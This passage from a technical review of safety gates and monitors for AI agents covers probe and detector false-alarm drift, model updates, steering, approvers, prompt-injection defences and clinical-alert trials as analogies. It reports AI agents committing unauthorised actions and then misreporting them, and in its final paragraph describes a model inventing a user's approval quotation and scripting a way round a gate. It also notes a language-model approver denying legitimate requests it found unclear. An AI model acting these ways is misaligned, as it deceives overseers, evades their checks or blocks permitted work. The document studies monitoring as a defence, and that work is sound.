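That defence doesn't cover the results in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), which tested jailbreak detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. The researchers set each detector's cut-off to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. A linear probe on Llama-2 then flagged 19.8% of real users' harmless prompts. MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with stored harmless and malicious examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model.

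Monitors that read text have the same weakness. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a classifier that compares an email agent's reply with the records it has read, to detect when the agent passes on planted instructions. Xiao set the cut-off so that at most 3 of 192 legitimate replies would trigger an alert, and none did. On 192 replies to new request templates, the same procedure produced 15 false alarms with one agent model and 69 with another. The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 templates, so far fewer than 192 were independent, and the new templates also used different record formats.

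| Monitor | Cut-off set on | Tested on | Intended rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Alpman and Altun | Harmless prompts from an injection dataset | Safe prompts that look dangerous | 5% | 27% |
| Transferred probe, Alpman and Altun | The same | The same | 5% | 31% |
| Linear probe on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues | Curated instructions | Real users' prompts | 5% | 19.8% |
| MTK on four models, Tehabsim and colleagues | Curated instructions | Real users' prompts | 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% |
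| Text-similarity classifier, Xiao | 24 request templates | 24 new templates | Under 2% | 7.8% and 35.9% |

Gao's AgentDojo audit is the closest case to a gate on tool calls. In it, a 10% budget became nearly 20% on new user tasks.

Increases of this size can cancel out a gate's entire benefit. With a base rate of 1% and a threshold probability of 5%, a gate that stops every attack has a net benefit of 0.0074 if its false-alarm rate is 5%. Any gate with a false-alarm rate above 19.2% has a negative net benefit, even if it stops every attack.

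Some probes remain predictive on new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that predicts when a model will mix up which fact belongs to which person or thing in its context. When the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material, the probe still predicted these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. With two changes at once, it did so in five of the six. But a probe can keep outperforming a baseline while its false-alarm rate at a fixed cut-off rises, so this result doesn't establish that a gate would keep working.

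### Probes after a model update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how unchanged probes perform after a developer updates the monitored model. The study used Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with linear probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and prompts a model should refuse. Combinations of these models and probes with six layers, five training samples and up to twelve updates gave 2,520 test cases.

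How much AUROC fell depended mainly on the type of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, reduced it by at least that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the fine-tuned model was also quantised. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by learning only a small addition to the weights. AUROC dropped below 0.70 in about one in seven fine-tuned cases.

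Losses were often larger at the low false-alarm rates a gate would use. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, from 0.983, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. For the harmful-request probes, the corresponding falls were 0.024 and 10 percentage points. These detection rates assume a cut-off that gives 1% false alarms on the updated model. A developer who kept the old cut-off would also have an unknown false-alarm rate.

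Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured false-alarm rates after model updates. They set cut-offs to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them unchanged across 16 public model updates, two of which they also tested on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 cases and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

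A small shift in the scores can cause this. If harmless scores are normally distributed, a cut-off with a 1% false-alarm rate lies 2.3 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would increase that rate to about 15%. For the normally distributed probe in the earlier examples, with gate B's cut-off, the same shift would increase the detection rate from 60% to 94%. A developer who watched only for missed attacks would think the gate had improved, but at a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 5%, its net benefit would have dropped from 0.0055 to 0.0015.

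AUROC fell by different amounts in the two studies, probably because they covered different kinds of updates. Duan fine-tuned models on narrow subjects such as removing private information, and the private-information probes were affected most, with large drops in 57% of cases. Shire and Kim mainly used general releases. Neither study tested probes that predict tool calls.

Pre-action probes have an extra difficulty, because an update can change what the agent does as well as how its activations represent the situation. Alpman and Altun found some evidence of this when they trained probes on one model and used them on another, after fitting a rotation between the two sets of activations on 600 unlabelled sentences. When the target was a property of the prompt, the transferred probes kept at least 94% of the above-chance AUROC on the main tasks. When the target was whether the model would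 change its answer to agree with the user, a logistic probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the two models often behaved differently on the same prompt, so the old labels were wrong for the new model. A developer with a pre-action probe may therefore have to run the updated agent on test tasks and record its actions again.

### Moving the cut-off or refitting the probe

The easiest repair is to move the cut-off. After an update, the developer runs a stored set of legitimate cases through the new model and finds the cut-off that flags the intended share of them. This requires no attack examples or new labels. Shire and Kim found that it brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. It also works after a change in traffic if the developer collects new legitimate cases, since the stored ones no longer represent the gate's inputs.

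Moving the cut-off controls false alarms, but detection may then be poor. When Alpman and Altun reset the cut-offs on other safe prompts from XSTest, every probe had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, as the method nearly guarantees. Detection was 86% for the probe trained on the model itself, and 81% or 51% for transferred probes, depending on how they were trained. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of certain kinds once the false-alarm rate was back under control. The test after a repair should therefore include known attacks, with results reported by attack type.

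If the ranking has deteriorated, the developer can try to realign the activations. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In the part of the experiment that tested repairs, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. However, a case counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or ended up above 0.70, which is a low bar for a gate. Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate after realignment was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map, and in 13 of 27 with a map limited to rotations. The developer should therefore set a new cut-off after realignment.

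Refitting the probe on labelled data from the new model is the most thorough option. In 42 of Duan's cases, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still in the activations and the old probe was using the wrong direction. Medical results are similar. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, describes a model that did moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and better after refitting on local patients, and concludes that simple models and local recalibration matter more than a complex design. The Gemini results are an exception, since a different probe design was useful on long prompts but no cut-off could have made the averaging probe useful there.

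### When to test again and when to abstain

Davis and colleagues concluded that hospitals should update models in response to rapid drift rather than rely on an annual or twice-yearly schedule. Hospitals have to detect drift from their records, but a developer who runs the agent's model knows when it changes and can run a new test with every release. A developer who uses another company's model may not be told about an update, so they would need to rerun a fixed set of cases regularly.

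Duan recommends testing probes again after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantisation. If there are too many probes to test, a model trained on details known before the update can predict which ones are likely to fail. When only 30% of the probes could be tested, using these predictions to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. But the model predicts falls in AUROC, which are a poor guide to whether the cut-off still works. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, a rule based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Estimating the new rate from the average and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others.

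Traffic can change at any time, so a developer has to watch for shifts continuously. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared recent scores with earlier ones using a standard statistical test. With a window of 100 scores, the test detected 86.8% of artificial shifts after an average of about 40 steps. On varied traffic, its false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated it on a representative sample. The shift detector can therefore fail for the same reason as the gate it monitors. Neither kind of check covers changes that the gate itself causes in the agent's behaviour, which appear only once the gate is in use.

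A gate can also abstain by ignoring the probe in conditions where nobody has tested it, such as a context longer than any in the validation data. The developer of the second Epic model similarly advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, in which patients fell ill before the model had produced a usable score. An evaluator should report the share of cases excluded this way alongside the detection rate, since a monitor can look accurate by abstaining from the hard cases.

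The developer still has to decide what the gate does with a call that has no score. If nothing else is known about the call, its risk is the base rate for that tool. If that rate is 1%, the gate should let a payment run and block a database deletion, based on the ranges worked out earlier for the fallible reviewer.

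## Experiments that block or escalate during a task

Net benefit, as calculated so far, assumes that blocking an attack prevents it and that every false block does the same harm. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what the agent does after the block. It may carry out a blocked attack by another route, and after a false block it may still finish the task or give up. To find out, researchers have to intervene during a task and compare the outcome with what happens without the intervention.

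### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. The critic monitors text rather than activations, and it predicts failure rather than unauthorised action. But a flag from a probe also interrupts the agent, so the same problem can arise.

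When the critic gave a probability of failure above 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. "Rollback" undid the agent's last action and let it try again. "Append" let the action stand and added a warning that the task was likely to fail. In each task, the system could intervene up to three times and the agent could take up to 15 actions.

Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), GAIA (general assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (household tasks). They tried rollback and append, each with raw and with recalibrated scores. The table gives success rates without the critic and with the best of these four variants.

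| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, the change in success ranged from 0 to −30 percentage points. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, the largest gain was 2.8 points. These figures use the best variant for each agent, so they favor the critic. The critic had an AUROC of 0.90 for MiniMax-M2.1, the agent it harmed most, so poor prediction doesn't explain the losses.

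### Recoveries, disruptions and the break-even failure rate

Suppose a share p of tasks fail when nobody intervenes. Intervention turns a share r of these into successes (the recovery rate), but it also turns a share d of the tasks that would have succeeded into failures (the disruption rate). Recoveries then make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p)·d, so the change in the success rate is

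gain = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The gain is positive when p/(1 − p) is greater than d/r. The two sides are equal at the break-even failure rate, which is

p* = d/(r + d)

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 points. The measured gain for rollback was 4.7 points, but this barely tests the formula, because r and d came from the same runs.

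The full set of 202 tasks is a better test. Qwen-3-8B failed on 94% of them, and with the pilot's r and d the formula predicts a gain of 8 points. Rollback gained only 1 to 2 points, so the prediction was correct in direction but too large. The pilot's estimate of d was bound to be rough because the pilot had so few successful runs to disrupt.

The same can be done for HotPotQA, because Vasudev and colleagues also calculated how much a perfect critic would gain by intervening only in tasks that were going to fail. Such a critic disrupts nothing, so its gain is p·r, and the difference between that and the actual gain is (1 − p)·d. For rollback with recalibrated scores, this gives:

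| Agent | Failure rate | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 46% | 81% |

All three agents failed less often than their break-even rate, so the critic hurt their performance. MiniMax-M2.1's performance fell the most because interventions caused it to fail nearly half of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

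Even the perfect critic would have gained only 4.0 to 7.7 points, while running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0. Running tasks twice is no use for irreversible tool calls, though, because the first run may already have sent a payment.

Some of these recoveries and disruptions happen by chance. For Qwen-3-8B, a second attempt without the critic would have rescued 11.0% of tasks, more than the 7.7% that succeeded only with the critic. Chance recoveries and disruptions cancel out in the gain, but they move the break-even rate towards the agent's own failure rate. An evaluator can reduce this effect by giving both runs the same random seed, or measure it by also comparing two runs without intervention.

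### How this differs from the threshold probability

The break-even failure rate d/(r + d) has the same form as the threshold probability L/(L + P), but it determines whether to turn the intervention on at all for a whole stream of tasks, and it is calculated from measurements of how the agent behaves. The threshold probability determines whether the gate should block a single call and depends on how people weigh the harms.

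Accuracy still matters, because a critic that never raised a false alarm would disrupt no good tasks. But d is the share of good tasks that the critic interrupts multiplied by the share of those interrupted tasks that then fail, and offline data can supply only the first share.

Vasudev and colleagues' formula also treats a recovery and a disruption as equally important. A developer worried about attacks can weight them in the same way as before. If p is the share of tasks in which an attack would succeed without the gate, r the share of those attacks that the gate prevents, and d the share of other tasks that it ruins, then

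net benefit = p·r − (1 − p)·d × p_t/(1 − p_t)

If every blocked attack stays blocked and every false block ruins the task, r is the detection rate and d is the false-alarm rate, which gives the original formula for net benefit. With r = 12%, d = 56% and a threshold probability of 5%, the gate would be worth using if attacks succeeded in more than about 20% of tasks. If the two errors counted equally, attacks would have to succeed in more than about 82% of tasks.

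### Better calibration did not solve the problem

Vasudev and colleagues used temperature scaling to correct the critic's overconfidence. It reduced expected calibration error from 0.245 to 0.136 for Qwen-3-8B and from 0.355 to 0.150 for GLM-4.7. For MiniMax-M2.1, whose scores needed little correction, the error fell from 0.133 to 0.129.

With rollback, success on HotPotQA barely changed, rising from 53.3% to 54.7% for Qwen-3-8B and falling from 70.3% to 68.7% for GLM-4.7. On ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B did slightly worse with the corrected scores, at 6.9% compared with 7.9%.

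With the cut-off fixed at 60%, temperature scaling has the same effect as raising the cut-off on the raw score. The fitted temperatures were 2.27 for Qwen-3-8B and 8.81 for GLM-4.7, which put the raw cut-offs at about 72% and 97%. The system therefore intervened less often, which helps when interventions do harm, but on ALFWorld they were doing some good.

Changing the critic's cut-off did not prevent the harm. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, success rates were 43% to 54% at cut-offs from 40% to 90%, compared with 57% without intervention. Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, while the critic gave 51% in the same comparison. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all, and timing the interruptions more accurately made little difference.

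Timing mattered more. In every HotPotQA task the critic ruined, it intervened in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. After a rollback, the agent often abandoned that answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions. A pre-action probe read at the start of a task could cause the same problem if the gate interrupts the agent immediately. Holding the score until the agent proposes a call would avoid some of these interruptions.

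### Steering an agent away from a violation

Fayyazi and colleagues tested a gate on unauthorised actions, rather than on the ordinary failures that the critic predicted. They used the CAPE-Bench tasks that come in authorised and unauthorised versions. They set the cut-off at the 90th percentile of the probe's scores for authorised critical actions in the development scenarios, so the gate wrongly flagged 10% of those actions. On new scenarios, it flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions.

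A flag caused the agent to write the turn again under steering, rather than blocking the call. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. To find the vector, Fayyazi and colleagues sampled several continuations from the same point in an episode, then subtracted the average activations of those that committed a violation from the average of those that avoided one. Because the continuations shared a context, the difference mostly reflects the agent's choice.

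Each test started from a recorded episode, cut off just before an unauthorised call, or just before the corresponding call in the authorised version. The agent continued from there with and without the gate, using the same random seed. The single-turn test used about 200 starting points of each kind per model, and most whole-episode tests used 100 unauthorised and 200 authorised ones.

Steering every turn, whether or not the probe flagged it, also reduced progress on legitimate work. Qwen3.8 normally made progress on 84% of authorised turns, but only on 35% under constant steering. For Gemma-4, the share fell from 89% to 58.5%. Steering only the flagged turns kept the share at 80% for Qwen3.8 and 81.5% for Gemma-4.

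### Prevented violations that came back

On Gemma-4, the gate reduced the share of starting points where the agent immediately committed a violation from 41% to 5.5%. But when Fayyazi and colleagues let the agent continue for six more turns without further gating, 70% of the prevented violations happened after all. The agent still had the same reasons to act in its context, and nothing stopped it the second time. On Qwen3.8 and Muse, 59% to 65% of the prevented violations later happened, compared with 16% on gpt-oss.

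A benchmark that stopped after the gated turn would have missed this. The effect on net benefit can be large. In the running example, if 70% of the attacks that gate B blocks happened anyway, the gate's net benefit at a 5% threshold would fall from 0.0055 to 0.0013.

Fayyazi and colleagues tried two stronger policies. The first applied the gate to every action for the rest of the episode. The second steered the agent after the first flag and sent each later flagged call to an approver before it ran. Each pair in the table gives the result without the policy, then with it.

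| | Gemma-4 | gpt-oss | Muse | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate one turn** | | | | |
| Violation on that turn | 41% → 5.5% | 68.5% → 51% | 17.5% → 9.5% | 26.6% → 4.3% |
| Violation by the end | 65.5% → 57.5% | 81% → 64% | 40.5% → 34% | 40.2% → 23.4% |
| Authorised work completed | 99% → 99% | 92% → 92% | 100% → 99.5% | 94% → 94% |
| **Gate every action** | | | | |
| Violation by the end | 68% → 15% | 77% → 63% | 38% → 17% | 41% → 5% |
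| Authorised work completed | 100% → 94% | 94% → 92.5% | 100% → 100% | 96.5% → 91.5% |
| **Gate, then ask** | | | | |
| Violation by the end | 70% → 9% | 78% → 60% | 35% → 20% | 41% → 7% |
| Authorised work completed | 99.5% → 100% | 93% → 93.5% | 100% → 99.5% | 95.5% → 95% |
| Reviews per authorised episode | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.51 | 0.045 |

On three of the four models, gating every action prevented far more violations than gating one turn. But repeated false alarms reduced the work completed by Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8 by five or six points. Asking an approver avoided almost all of this loss, because the approver could let legitimate calls through.

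The policy worked much less well on gpt-oss, where 60% of the unauthorised episodes still ended in a violation. One likely reason is that the system runs the rewritten call without scoring it again. In the single-turn test on gpt-oss, steering prevented only 38 of about 137 immediate violations. Since the gate flags at least 84% of violations, most of the flagged turns probably still contained one after the rewrite. The system asked the approver only about later flags, which was too late to stop these violations. Sending the first flag to the approver as well would fix this but require more reviews.

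Preventing violations also reduced false reports about them. Across Gemma-4, gpt-oss and Qwen3.8, the share of episodes in which the agent committed a violation and then misreported it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%.

### An approver who knows the answer

The simulated approver in these tests applied each scenario's permission rule, so it was much more reliable than a typical human reviewer. In Gemma-4's 100 unauthorised episodes, it received 51 requests, approving 22 and denying 29. A reviewer who wrongly approved a fifth of those 29 would let through up to six more violations, and the violation rate could rise from 9% to about 15%.

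Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a language model as the approver, giving it the transcript without the agent's private reasoning. It agreed with the simulated approver on only 61% of 521 requests. Its 65 wrong approvals were for harmless actions such as reading files and sending ordinary messages. More seriously, it denied 139 legitimate requests because it had been told to deny anything unclear. In the worst case, these denials would have reduced Muse's completed work from 99.5% to 85%.

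When the model could refer unclear requests to the simulated approver, which stood in for a person, it referred about a quarter of them. Even under worst-case assumptions, violations stayed within one point of their earlier level, and completed work fell only on Muse, to 96%. These results come from replaying logged requests. Nobody has yet tested the arrangement live, where each referral would change what the agent does next.

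### How many reviews it takes to prevent one violation

The Gemma-4 results can be turned into an estimate of the reviewers' workload. At the unauthorised starting points, asking an approver reduced violations from 0.70 to 0.09 per episode, so it prevented 0.61. It required 0.51 reviews per unauthorised episode and 0.12 per authorised one. If a share q of all episodes are of the unauthorised kind, then

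reviews per violation prevented = [0.51q + 0.12(1 − q)]/(0.61q)

With q at 13%, this comes to about 2 reviews for each violation prevented. That value is the share of CAPE-Bench episodes in which Gemma-4 committed a violation after reading the fact that made the action unauthorised, so it reflects a test set with many temptations to act without authorisation. With q at 1%, preventing one violation takes about 20 reviews, and at 0.1% it takes nearly 200. At these lower values, almost all the reviews come from authorised episodes.

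In the earlier escalation example, the harm from one unauthorised call equalled the cost of 95 reviews. By that standard, 20 reviews per violation would be worthwhile, but 200 would not.

This calculation assumes that results at the selected test points carry over to ordinary traffic, which is uncertain. Every unauthorised episode started just before a call the agent had already made once, and every authorised one started just before a critical action. Ordinary episodes with no critical action might need fewer reviews, and longer ones might need more.

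Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a different gate on gpt-oss in a live loop, with 1,296 runs in each arm. This gate combined a detector with a check that looked up the deciding fact before the agent acted. Violations fell from 13.7% to 4.2%, but task success also fell by 4.6 percentage points. That is about one task lost for every two violations prevented, which is worthwhile if a violation does 19 times as much harm as a lost task.

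### A text monitor did equally well

These results did not depend on reading activations. In the single-turn test, Fayyazi and colleagues replaced the probe with a text monitor, a language model that read the agent's reasoning, and aimed for the same false-alarm rate. Only the probe prevented the violation at 16 starting points, and only the text monitor did at 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had predicted that the probe would prevent more.

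The text monitor still reduced violations when the agents were told to keep permissions out of their reasoning. In those episodes, 22% ended in a violation with the probe and 19% with the text monitor, compared with 45% with neither. The probe's advantages here are its speed and low cost.

### Two benchmarks the gate was not built for

The CAPE-Bench probe flagged only 7% to 9% of attacker-planted calls on AgentDojo, where agents tend to believe that the attacker's instructions come from the user. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks. They call this calibration, but it required labelled attacks and changed the probe's weights as well as its cut-off. They kept the steering vector from CAPE-Bench.

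On 68 new tasks, gating every action with the refitted probe reduced the attack success rate from 11.7% to 5.7% on Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% on gpt-oss. Neither model completed fewer tasks when there was no attack. The probe also detected attacks with goals that were not in its training data. However, every attack used the same format, an instruction signed in the user's name, so the result may not hold for attacks written differently.

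The original gate made no difference on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. With gpt-oss as the agent, 14.2% of episodes contained a policy violation without the gate and 15.0% with it. The agent was mostly breaking rules it hadn't checked, so there was little in its activations for the probe to detect. When the history clearly stated that the action was forbidden, the three agents tested took it anyway at no more than 1 of 99 decision points. To catch violations of unchecked rules, a gate would have to look up the rule itself, as with the uninformed violations on CAPE-Bench.

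### What agents do after a block

Unlike steering, which gives the agent another attempt, a block leaves the agent to work out what to do next. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tracked what agents did after being blocked by AttriGuard, a defence against prompt injection. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would propose the same call if outside text influenced it less. They ran each of 14 tasks five times with the defence on and five times with it off, under three conditions.

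In one condition, the outside text contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's. AttriGuard reduced the share of runs in which the unauthorised action took effect from 24.3% to 2.9%. It blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked.

AttriGuard also blocked nine legitimate calls, and none of those runs recovered. Agents could return to the authorised action after the gate blocked a wrong one, but when it blocked the authorised action, they didn't find another way to achieve the same result. Nine runs from a handful of tasks are too few to establish a general rate, but they show that agents don't always work around a false block.

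When no instruction conflicted with the user's, AttriGuard also reduced the share of runs that achieved what the user had authorised. The share fell from 41 in 70 to 35 in 70 with no added instruction, and from 60 in 70 to 52 in 70 with an added instruction that agreed with the user's. Under conflict it rose from 38 to 47, although the confidence interval for that change includes zero. Whether AttriGuard helps users overall therefore depends on how often attacks occur.

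A block can also weaken the gate. In the version that Ahad and colleagues tested, some blocks made AttriGuard skip its next check. As a result, 18 of 168 sensitive calls ran unchecked, and two of them carried out the unauthorised action. This was a fault in one implementation, and a small patch fixed it, but an evaluation that ended at the first block would not have revealed it.

### Randomised trials of clinical alerts

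Hospitals face the same problem, since an accurate alert helps patients only if it leads doctors to do something useful. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a randomised trial of 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. Software used blood tests to identify patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. For each patient, it then chose at random whether to show doctors a pop-up alert or only record the alert.

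The alert applied the standard definition of the condition, so it was almost always correct. Only 11 patients entered the trial because of laboratory errors. Any failure to help patients therefore had to come from what happened after the alert.

Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the other group (relative risk 1.02, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.13). Doctors did notice the alerts, since they recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients instead of 63% and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% instead of 34.8%. But they consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups, and the changes in care were too small or too poorly targeted to improve the outcome.

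At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. Wilson and colleagues could not explain the difference. Extra fluids, the number of other alerts and the type of staff who received the alert did not account for it. They suggest that alerts may have distracted doctors from more important care or pushed them into unnecessary treatment. They grouped the hospitals this way only after seeing the results, so the finding needs confirmation. Even so, it casts doubt on their assumption that an informational alert posed minimal risk, which was their reason for not asking patients for consent.

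Later research on kidney alerts has had mixed results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments in a trial of 2,208 patients. The combination changed care but did not improve outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury was less likely to get worse in patients with alerts.

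Alerts that recommend a specific action may work better. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023), Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues tested alerts about patients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys. According to Zoler, in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, doctors stopped more of these drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup of the more than 5,000 participants. A flag on a tool call could similarly show the agent or reviewer what is wrong, such as a recipient the user never named. But more detail doesn't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the critic's generic warning with an explanation of the suspected problem, success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1.

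An evaluator can copy the silent alerts by running the probe on every task and choosing at random whether its flags take effect. Randomising whole tasks works better than randomising individual calls, because a block changes what the agent does afterwards. If attacks are rare, the trial has to be large. A 90% chance of detecting a fall in successful attacks from 1% to 0.5% of tasks would require more than 6,000 tasks in each group. Simulated tasks need fewer runs, because the evaluator can restart an agent from the same point with and without the gate.

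Randomised data can also show where to intervene. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts, describes an earlier trial of about 2,400 patients that found no overall benefit. Researchers then applied uplift modelling, which predicts how much an alert would change a patient's outcome rather than how likely a bad outcome is. The patients who seemed most likely to benefit included older people, women and those with lower initial creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. With enough data from randomised blocking, a developer could train a probe in the same way to predict whether blocking a call would change how the task ends.

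## Evidence from gates and alerts in live use

Once a gate blocks calls in live use, its decisions determine which outcomes developers can observe. A blocked call never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done, and developers usually examine an allowed call only if something goes wrong. The resulting records can make a gate look much better or much worse than it is. Correcting this bias requires deliberate sampling and experiments. Developers have published few of the figures needed to judge the gates now in use.

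### What the records leave out

Gate B from the earlier examples flags 60 of the 100 unauthorised calls in a stream of 10,000, along with 99 legitimate ones. Suppose reviewers label every flagged call correctly, but the developer discovers only 4 of the 40 unauthorised calls that the gate allowed and counts the other 36 as legitimate.

| | True figures | Figures from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised calls flagged | 60 | 60 |
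| Unauthorised calls allowed | 40 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 94% |
| Base rate | 1% | 0.64% |

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It doesn't affect gate B's net benefit, because the formula uses only true and false positives, and the reviewers have labelled all of those. At a threshold probability of 5%, the records give the correct net benefit, 0.0055. The developer can therefore tell whether the gate is better than no gate, as long as reviewers can judge whether a blocked call was authorised.

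The developer can't tell from the records whether a lower cut-off would be better. If gates A and B are two cut-offs on the same probe, 30 of the 40 missed calls score between them. Suppose only 3 of those 30 have been discovered. At a threshold of 2%, gate A's net benefit would appear to be 0.0042 instead of 0.0070, and the developer would wrongly stay with gate B, which scores 0.0058.

### Models that change their own test data

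Labeling calls by whether they did harm causes the opposite error. Gate B blocked 60 attacks before they could do harm, so all of these correct blocks would count as false alarms. A probe refitted on those labels would learn to give attacks low scores.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the medical version in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). If a model prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the model's predictions no longer match the outcomes. The model appears to degrade faster when it and the treatment work better. Refitting may not be the best response, and Lenert and colleagues recommend modelling the treatment together with the outcome.

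A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, which is below the 10% that doctors require before using a machine to oxygenate the blood. Without the machine the patient dies, and a model retrained on such deaths predicts even lower survival for the next patient.

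Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that AUROC won't reveal the harm caused by acting on a model's predictions. In their main example, a cancer centre that gives everyone palliative radiotherapy decides to reserve it for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook but respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

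Suppose, as an invented example, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without. The new policy lowers overall survival from 60% to 50%. It also raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

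The reverse is true for a gate that starts blocking high-risk calls where none were blocked before. Successful blocks reduce harm among high-scoring calls, bringing their harm rate closer to that of low-scoring calls. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a fall in AUROC therefore means the gate helped, and a rise means it did harm. That setting assumes one binary feature and an unchanging population, which is unrealistic when attackers adapt to the gate.

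They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has changed no outcomes. Suppose 40% of tasks with a certain score ended in a successful attack before the gate was on. If 40% still do once the gate is blocking calls in those tasks, the blocks aren't reducing successful attacks.

These results concern outcomes that the intervention can change. The gate's action doesn't affect whether the user had authorised a call, so labelling calls by authorisation avoids the most direct form of the problem. However, labellers shouldn't see the probe's score, because their labels may then repeat its mistakes. Reviewers making live decisions have good reason to see the score, so labelling and live review are best kept separate.

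Even when calls are labelled by authorisation, the gate can change the agent's later calls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two cases from the company's own use of its agents. When a check required the user's explicit approval for a deletion, Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written. During an outage of another gate, a near-final version of the model wrote a script to get round future outages and saved it for reuse. Neither action would have appeared in data recorded without a gate.

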